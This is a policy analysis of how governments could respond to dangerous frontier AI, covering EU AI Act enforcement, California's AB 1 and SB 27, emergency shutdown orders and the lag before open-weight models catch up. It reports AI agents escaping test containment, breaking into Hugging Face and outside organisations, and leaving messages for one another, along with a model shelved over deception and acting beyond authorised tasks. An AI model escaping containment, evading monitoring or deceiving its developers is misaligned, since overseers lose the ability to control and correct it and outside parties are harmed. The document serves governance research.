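The Act's strictest rules cover the most advanced general-purpose models, which may pose what the law calls systemic risks. The dangers listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* include cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If the Commission suspects a problem, it can escalate:

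1. It requests documents and information from the developer.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
3. It requires the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
4. It fines a developer that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate.

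The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation is enough for a fine, according to Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted by The Next Web.

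Before its enforcement powers began in August, the European Commission could only ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It asked for months before the company agreed in June. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a Commission spokesperson promised to secure access once the powers began, if necessary. Anthropic may have agreed partly because it expected the Commission to do so. But in June the US government also used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos, so a European order to share the model could have forced Anthropic to choose which government to obey.

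### Warnings from the scientific panel

The AI Act also links warnings to these powers. A panel of independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* describes these alerts as part of the panel's enforcement role. The panel may send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model should fall under the stricter rules, and it must set out the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then use its investigative powers after informing a board of member-state representatives, but it does not have to. Unlike an incident report to Cal OES, a qualified alert goes directly to officials who can act on it.

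Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on a scientific panel's qualified alerts from August 2025 until it gained full powers a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

The panel does not appear to have sent an alert since then either. It held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October and then suggested questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work and a further meeting on 23 November without mentioning an alert. This is not conclusive, because an alert could be confidential. By October an alert would have added little, since both companies had disclosed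 the hacks and the AI Office could request information without one. Alerts matter most when the panel's scientists notice a danger that officials have missed.

### From talks to a possible investigation

The Commission began with the mildest of its options. By 31 July it was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the material insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the escape had affected the EU and what the company had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that newer models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act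 Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

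By then 136 days had passed since OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, and the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. California's Attorney General, who had no special powers over AI and relied on general consumer law, took 118 days to investigate, issue a subpoena and file a lawsuit. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Commission's powers were new and a regulator that may eventually recall a product has reason to prepare carefully. Even so, having the authority to act did not make the Commission faster.

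Politics may also discourage the Commission from using its stronger powers. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. In an open letter, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of measures, up to removal from the market. According to Uuk, the signatories also warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs more capacity to check those declarations.

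### The exemption for research and testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore cannot act on the 2026 incidents, because they happened during tests. The argument is strongest for the unreleased research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI meant to keep them inside a closed environment, so their escape fits that definition poorly.

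If the lawyers are right, Europe's law misses the same events as California's, but for a different reason. SB 53 covers models inside a company but requires injury or enormous damage before most incidents count. The AI Act defines risk more broadly but may not apply until a company sells the model. A recall power is also of little use against a model that is not on the market. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that systems a company builds only for its own use remain largely outside any formal regime, even though companies often run their most capable models internally first.

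### The American shutdown proposals

California's advisers addressed internal use directly in their recommendations of 18 November. These followed Newsom's September order reviving the vetoed "kill switch", as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. According to the Governor of California, the state would set baseline standards itself, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would prepare verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

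Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan put much of this into a bill, AB 1, on 7 December. The bill would amend SB 53, according to her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Mowshowitz, a commentator who read the full text, adds in *RTFB* (2026) that it would cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power that SB 53 specifies.

| | SB 53 | AB 1, as introduced |
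|---|---|---|
| Training threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Outside checks on large developers | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state work inside the company |
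| Emergency orders | None | Cal OES can order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information about it |

The spending test would cover a company that trains powerful models but has little to sell yet. The state would assign the evaluators, so a developer could not choose a lenient one, as it might when hiring an auditor under the Illinois law. Bauer-Kahan intends the wider definition of an incident to cover the previous summer's losses of control.

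AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials could use emergency orders to halt a training run. The power to order disclosure may be just as useful. Attorney General Bonta says a subpoena did not get him a full account from OpenAI, but Cal OES could demand one during an incident.

Bonta is co-sponsoring AB 1, and the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, so the bill has powerful support. But a law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to bring it into force immediately.

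Senator Becker's companion bill, SB 27, would restrict developers before any particular warning arrives. It would limit the share of computing power they devote to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. Mowshowitz supports both bills but says he would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials would implement it badly.

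In Congress, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers. The article also describes a revised version of another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which has no such power but would create a federal Office of AI Security, guarantee verification organisations access inside companies, and add civil penalties for near misses. Such penalties could encourage companies to hide harmless failures.

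Both federal proposals will need new support in the Congress that starts in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys Uuk cites. The President could still veto any bill.

### Objections to emergency orders

Bureau of AI objects that California's "emergency" and the federal "serious and immediate danger" depend on judgement rather than measurement. An official who does not know how much evidence is enough might wait too long or act on a rumour. But a precise trigger can also fail, because a developer could design a model to score just below it and nobody can list every danger in advance.

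How much evidence an official needs also depends on what the order would cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order would prevent $300 million in damage if a danger is real. If pausing an internal test costs $2 million, the order is worthwhile when the chance of real danger is above 0.7 per cent. If switching off a model that thousands of businesses use costs $200 million, the chance has to be above 67 per cent. A law could therefore let officials pause a test on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence to switch off a widely used model.

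The procedures may also fail when someone tries to use them. Bureau of AI uses the term "paper control" for an order that nobody can carry out, or whose effects on other systems nobody has mapped. For example, a hospital whose appointment system relies on a model needs a way to keep working without the model. California addresses this by requiring verified containment plans. A drill would show how long a shutdown takes and what else stops working.

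American safety law already lets regulators in other industries issue orders that take effect before a court reviews them, though AI companies may object to such a power. A mine owner must obey an imminent danger order at once and can challenge it afterwards. The Supreme Court upheld a similar power over surface coal mines in 1981. In aviation, someone whose certificate the FAA suspends in an emergency has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether the emergency was real, and the NTSB must decide within five days. An AI law could copy that timetable, so that a mistaken order would last days rather than months.

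Misuse is harder to rule out. The Pentagon has already used its position as a buyer against Anthropic, and a government with a shutdown power could threaten a company in a similar dispute. Lawmakers could require officials to give written reasons, limit the grounds to physical danger and serious cyberattacks, and make every order expire unless a judge extends it. Those limits would help a company that goes to court more than one that quietly gives in to a threat.

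Finally, Cal OES is not a technical agency, so its staff may struggle to judge what an AI model is doing. Federal agencies are not clearly better placed. Mehta notes that neither the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has a mandate to collect AI incident reports or enforce a response. AB 1 would partly solve the problem by placing evaluators where they can see the evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the bill also has a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center.

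### What has to be ready beforehand

An order to the developer is only one part of a response. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Someone has to detect the copying, one agency has to take charge, and officials need authority over the cloud company as well as the developer.

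Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should identify the capabilities they would need across many possible crises, without trying to predict which will happen. They drew up scenarios involving loss of control, biological threats, cyberattacks and seizures of power. For each scenario, they asked whether a government capability would apply, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how much the capability would help and how much harm it might do to others.

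The team judged that in most cases a government could not use the capability in time without specific preparation. Existing institutions seemed better prepared for biological and cyber crises than for loss of control. The team rated the ability to contain a deployed model as decisive in 32 per cent of the scenarios, more than any other capability it rated, and mobilising institutions as decisive in only 4 per cent. This gives some support to people who want powers to act, but the figures are very tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so itself instead of asking a panel of experts.

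Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of being ready, independently of the others, all 12 would be ready only 28 per cent of the time. A legislature that created a shutdown power and neglected the other 11 capabilities would have done little to prepare for those scenarios.

Mehta's proposal focuses on the delay between discovering a danger and acting on it. Company testers, outside researchers or government evaluators would send structured reports to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a standing group for that kind of threat, so nobody would have to decide during the emergency who should respond. The group would already have a plan, such as isolating a network or revoking access, and would be independent of the company that sent the report.

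A second part of the proposal would tighten controls automatically as risk grows, much as banking rules require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. One of Mehta's measures multiplies three quantities:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach both range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, scores 4 × 10^25. If its developer confines it to a test environment and reach falls to 0.01, the score is one-fiftieth as high. A high score would lead to stricter network isolation, fewer tools for the model and more audits.

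The break-in at Hugging Face shows the weakness of this formula. OpenAI believed that its agents were in a closed environment, so the formula would have given them almost no reach. Mehta anticipates this problem by setting a minimum reach for very capable models and recalculating the score whenever reach changes. OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet in May. Under Mehta's proposal, a new calculation should then have tightened the controls, but only if somebody had reported what they saw. Mehta proposes to start with a voluntary pilot, and nobody has yet tested whether the scores predict danger.

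Timing also matters, because a government can restrict training much more easily than it can restrict a finished model. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, so a developer that deletes its copy cannot prove that no other copy exists. If a thief has already copied the weights, a shutdown order would stop the developer but would not prevent the thief from running the model. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but these practical points matter even to someone who wants only a narrow emergency power.

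Training thresholds also become outdated. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 after seven months to two years. AB 1's lower threshold could therefore be out of date by the time the law took effect, unless officials could revise it without new legislation.

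### A model that OpenAI withheld by choice

For comparison, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the month before its planned release, without any use of state power. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

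OpenAI had the test results, the expertise to understand them and complete authority over the model, and it acted before the public could use the model. A state agency would have needed weeks to reach the same position. But OpenAI was under pressure. By the time the decision became public, state, federal and European officials were already questioning the company about Hugging Face. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do without government scrutiny.

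OpenAI also set the standard that the model failed, and could lower it later. Another company might have released a similar model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new model. Cancelling a release does not stop a company from using the model internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running internally.

### Prevented or only cut short?

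None of the powers described here was in force during the incidents of May to July 2026. If they had been, and the research exemption had not blocked them, they would probably have affected each incident differently.

| Incident | What might have prevented it | What an emergency order could have done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over a German website, from May | Independent checks on the test environment | Ended it sooner, if someone had reported it |
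| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | The same checks, or a pause in testing after the signs in May or June | Very little once the attack began |
| An Anthropic model enters three outside organisations during testing | Independent checks on the test environment | Nothing until someone noticed |
| Criminals use AI in a wave of cyberattacks, from September | None of these powers | Little, unless the attackers depended on a model that its developer still controlled |

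Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own test, so officials would not have known in time which company to order to stop. A shutdown power could have helped only if someone had used it earlier.

Under AB 1's 24-hour deadline, a report on the alert of 27 June would have reached Cal OES by 28 June, about two weeks before the attack, if the new definition of an incident covered agents leaving messages for one another. Cal OES could then have ordered OpenAI to pause the test. But OpenAI's staff had seen the alert and let the test continue, and officials with a short written report and less technical knowledge might well have made the same decision. An evaluator inside the company, with access to the logs and no deadline for finishing the test, would have been more likely to object.

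A rule agreed in advance would have depended less on anyone's judgement. Mengesha and colleagues describe "if-then commitments", in which a developer decides beforehand how it will respond to a particular event. If OpenAI had been bound to pause any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission, its staff would have had to stop in late May, more than a month before the break-in. A company can adopt such a rule voluntarily, but competition gives it a reason to make exceptions. A regulator with power to act could require the rule, send evaluators to check that staff follow it, and penalise a company that ignores it. In the incidents of 2026, that routine authority over testing would probably have prevented more harm than the power to order an emergency shutdown.

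## What can governments do once equivalent models can be downloaded?

Officials can supervise a developer's tests, or order an emergency shutdown, only while a company controls the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave up that control of Kimi K3.1 Pro when it published the model's weights on 4 November 2026. If a government had ordered Moonshot the next day to withdraw the model, the company could have deleted its download page and switched off its paid service, but anyone who had already copied the files could have kept using them.

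*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, customer bans and filters do not apply to downloaded copies of a model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests carries over to the copies, but anyone who has the weights can often undo it.

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), US government testers found that this Chinese open-weight model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack when the testers didn't say that the purpose was criminal.

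### How far behind are open-weight models?

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. This is how long a government has to prepare. Raschka (2026) measured the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using a general index of AI ability. For each open model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

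By that method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. No open model had overtaken it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, calculated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January, up from its earlier estimate of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

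Researchers have tested hacking ability separately. AISI compared open and closed models on short exercises and on simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an Epoch AI index made only of cybersecurity tests.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 2 months for the best open model at release, 6 for the best American one |
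| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2 only) | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2 only) | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's two results come from the same model, so a government can't assume that a general lag holds for the ability it is worried about. None of the estimates covers biological weapons.

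The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The longer figure may be closer to the truth, because developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not. Raschka points out that the real interval may also be longer because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If so, a government that learned of an ability during internal use would have more time than these figures suggest.

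In July AISI could not say whether open models would reproduce the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, largely answers that question. On three new simulated networks, the Kimi model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, five months before the Kimi weights came out. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic had predicted in April that equally capable models were 6 to 12 months away, and a downloadable one seems to have arrived near the start of that range.

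### Rules on future releases

Nobody can recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, but governments can still try to influence the next release, though their legal powers vary. The European Commission can restrict or recall open-weight models that pose systemic risks, so it could in principle order a developer not to release one in the EU. No general American law requires a company to get permission before publishing weights. Export controls, which Washington used on Mythos in June, mostly do not apply to information that anyone can obtain. The Commerce Department's January 2025 export rules for the weights of the most powerful models exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped the rules that May.

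A developer could also challenge a ban on free-speech grounds. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is an open question whether it also protects model weights, which are numbers that no person can read. A company planning a release would have a strong reason to ask a court to decide.

In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. It had found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out, so it proposed that officials collect and evaluate more evidence and act if the risks grew. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind that work, and his AI plan that July encouraged open-weight releases.

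CAISI, part of the same department, took over the monitoring and has tested several Chinese open-weight models, but the government has done much less to act on the results. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House set up a voluntary scheme to review some closed models for cyber risk, but it did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

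An American ban would also not have covered the most capable open model. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one, so stopping Amazon from publishing Ergo would not have reduced what an attacker could download. A rule that did reduce it would need China's agreement or the cooperation of Chinese companies. Barnett suggests that the American and Chinese governments start by exchanging information about their data centres and their models' abilities, and cites the nuclear inspections that Washington and Moscow accepted despite deep distrust. Arms control agreements usually take years to negotiate, and even a good one would not bind a thief who posted stolen weights anonymously.

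Foreign models can sometimes be tested for a short period before their weights are released. British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Moonshot had already announced that it would release the weights of K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, at the end of the month. K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The result was reassuring, but if it had been alarming, the two governments would have had about a week to persuade a Chinese company to change its release plans.

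Governments could also try to lengthen the lag. The Decoder reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of an Anthropic model and of using export-controlled Nvidia chips. If he is right, closed developers could slow their followers by detecting customers who collect outputs in bulk, and stricter enforcement of chip controls might also help. Neither measure would affect models that people have already downloaded.

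### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can try to leave a dangerous skill out of a model before it publishes the weights. Moonshot is the best-documented case. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security material in a large general dataset and to security exercises in a later stage, when the model learned by practising tasks. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

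Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, testing both on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run arbitrary code on the target.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
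| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

According to figures in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next without the cuts. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. An attacker for whom the difference mattered could use DeepSeek's model instead.

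The effect was probably small because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Moonshot could not have made the model much worse at hacking without making it worse at programming, which is what its customers want. Removing a dangerous ability may work better in biology, where dangerous tasks depend more on particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the training data of small models. The filtering withstood far more retraining than earlier safeguards had, although the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a question.

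American law does not require a developer to remove anything from its training data. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks, which they can do partly by removing data. For a willing developer, the main drawback is the delay from filtering the data and repeating part of the training. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after K3. The obvious way around the measure is to retrain the finished model on the removed material. Security textbooks and descriptions of old attacks are easy to find, and retraining costs far less than building a model.

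Moonshot also stated the principle that open weights should not extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier notes that outsiders cannot check this comparison because it relies on Moonshot's own test. If other open-weight developers adopted the principle and let someone check that they followed it, governments could plan around a minimum lag between closed and open-weight models.

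### Hosting sites and rented computers

Most people download open models from a few large websites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. A government can ask such a site to remove a model, and the site can do so within hours. Forcing a site to remove a model is much harder. American copyright law lets owners demand the removal of stolen work, but a developer that published its weights on purpose cannot claim they were stolen. EU law requires hosting companies to act when notified of illegal content, but a model is not illegal merely because it is dangerous.

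In late February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them, but people continued to share the files directly with each other. Takedowns make a model harder for casual searchers to find, and they are most useful in the first hours after a leak. Barnett thinks authorities might stop the spread if only a small group had the weights, but they would struggle to prove that nobody had made another copy.

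Governments have another option with the largest open models because these are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. That would nearly fill the memory of eight high-end AI chips with 192 gigabytes each. Few criminals own such a machine. Most would rent one or pay a company that runs the model for its customers, and that company could check who they are and look for signs of an attack.

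In January 2021 President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department proposed the rules three years later and had not finalised them by the end of 2025. Cloud companies can still check customers voluntarily, and the large ones already screen them against sanctions lists and for payment fraud.

A check on large customers would catch somebody retraining a model on a lot of rented hardware, but it would probably miss an individual attack, which can cost too little to draw a provider's attention. AISI estimated that a long attempt to attack one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Attackers can also avoid the check by using stolen accounts, renting from a provider in another country or running a smaller model on their own machines.

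### Screening DNA orders

Someone who uses a model to design a dangerous virus still has to make the virus, which usually means ordering DNA from a manufacturer. Careful manufacturers compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. These checks work the same way whichever model the customer used, and even if they used none.

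The leading companies have voluntarily screened orders for synthetic DNA since 2009. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but this rule did not apply to buyers without federal funding, such as terrorists. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 90 days with one that was easier to enforce, and the deadline passed without a replacement.

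Screening of DNA orders has failed tests. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the material. A customer can also evade screening by splitting an order between companies, buying from one that does not screen, or using a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software no longer recognised their genes. The software's makers issued an update, which still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

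That update followed a warning the companies could act on. The researchers told them before publishing, and they changed their software without waiting for a new law. A report that a model can evade screening would be useful to a DNA supplier in the same way, but SB 53 does not provide for sending such reports to suppliers.

### Criminal law and better defences

Breaking into computers has been a federal crime in the United States since the 1980s, and making a biological weapon has been one since 1990. These laws apply whether or not the offender used an open model, and the government can enforce them without early warning or preparation. They also cover attempts, so the police can act before anyone is hurt.

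Criminal laws work slowly, and mainly on people the police can reach. Robert Tappan Morris, an American student who had not tried very hard to hide, was convicted by a jury 14 months after he released his self-copying program. Ransomware gangs often operate from countries that will not extradite them. Legislators could make it a crime to publish a model that its developer knew to be catastrophically dangerous. That might deter a company with offices and executives, but it would do little to prevent anonymous uploads.

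Governments can still help the people under attack. They already have the authority to fund security work, share intelligence and tell hospitals or power companies what to fix first. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during OpenAI's break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

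Fixing software can even help attackers for a time. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a security fix in its code before the update reaches users. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. Software makers can respond by distributing fixes sooner after writing them.

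### What could a warning still set off?

Whether any of these measures is ready in time depends on the lag between the closed model and its open equivalent. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous ability in month 0, when its developer releases it, and an open equivalent appears in month 6. The developer takes about two weeks to report the ability and officials take another two weeks to pass the report on, so the warning reaches the people who can act on it in month 1. The lead times below are rough assumptions, and "in time" means only that the measure is ready before the open model appears.

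| Measure | Lead time after the warning | Ready in | Six-month lag | Three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree takedown procedures with large hosting sites | 1 month | Month 2 | In time | In time |
| Urgent patching by organisations with security staff | 1 month | Month 2 | In time | In time |
| Voluntary customer checks by large computing providers | 3 months | Month 4 | In time | Too late |
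| Software updates at DNA suppliers that already screen | 3 months | Month 4 | In time | Too late |
| Data removal by a willing open-weight developer | 4 months | Month 5 | In time | Too late |
| Upgrades at small hospitals and businesses | 9 months | Month 10 | Too late | Too late |
| A new state law on AI developers | 13 months | Month 14 | Too late | Too late |
| Compulsory checks by computing providers or DNA suppliers | 24 months | Month 25 | Too late | Too late |
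| An international agreement on releases | 36 months | Month 37 | Too late | Too late |

The 13 months for a state law is roughly how long California's AB 1 would take from its introduction to its normal starting date. The table leaves out criminal law because that is already in force.

With a six-month lag, the warning can trigger five of the nine measures, all of which are voluntary or use existing authority. With a three-month lag, only two are left, and neither is much help to the people in most danger, because takedowns are easy to avoid and the organisations that can patch within a month already have the best security.

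An earlier warning would change the second result. If the developer noticed the ability two months before releasing the model and reported it then, the warning would arrive a month before the release instead of a month after. Customer checks and DNA software would be ready in month 2, and the open-weight developer could finish removing data in month 3, just in time. SB 53's summaries of internal use are meant to reveal this kind of danger, but they are normally due only every three months. A developer that found the ability the day after filing could keep to that schedule and not report it for three months, the length of the whole lag.

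Passing laws in advance would help more. If DNA suppliers already had to screen every order, and an agency could add new types of sequence to the list, a compulsory measure might take one or two months instead of 24. Laws passed in advance could speed up customer checks in the same way.

### Is the warning too late to matter?

AISI treats the lag between closed models and their downloadable equivalents as preparation time. Defenders can learn what the best closed models can do, and sometimes use them, before attackers have the same ability without safeguards. On this view, a warning matters more when a model will soon be downloadable than when a company can switch it off, because there will be no later chance to correct a mistake. Slow measures can still help, since a law that takes effect in month 14, too late for one model, may be in place before the next.

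Barnett is more pessimistic. He wants developers to report dangerous abilities, but he doubts that anyone will recognise the point after which it is too late to act, so he urges governments to impose controls before they have clear evidence. He is mainly concerned about models capable of catastrophe, for which a few months of preparation might achieve nothing. Papadatos thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities in the first place.

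Some supporters of open models have become less sure. After a run of serious software flaws in October, Nathan Lambert, a writer on open models who has long defended them, asked whether he had misjudged the danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He also thought that repairs to the internet had sped up and that overstretched emergency responders were a sign that the system was working.

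For ordinary cybercrime, paying to fix known weaknesses is likely to achieve more than a faster warning would. Most victims of the attacks in late 2026 appear to have had old, known weaknesses, and another three months of lag would not have given them the money or staff to fix them.

A biological threat would be different, because no government can vaccinate a population within a month. The fastest vaccine programme took 11 months, from the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to the first American authorisation that December, and most people waited longer for a dose. Eleven months is longer than any of the estimates of the open-weight lag. If an open model gave real help to someone building a pandemic virus, a warning would come too late for a vaccine, but it might reach DNA suppliers in time if the law already required them to check orders.
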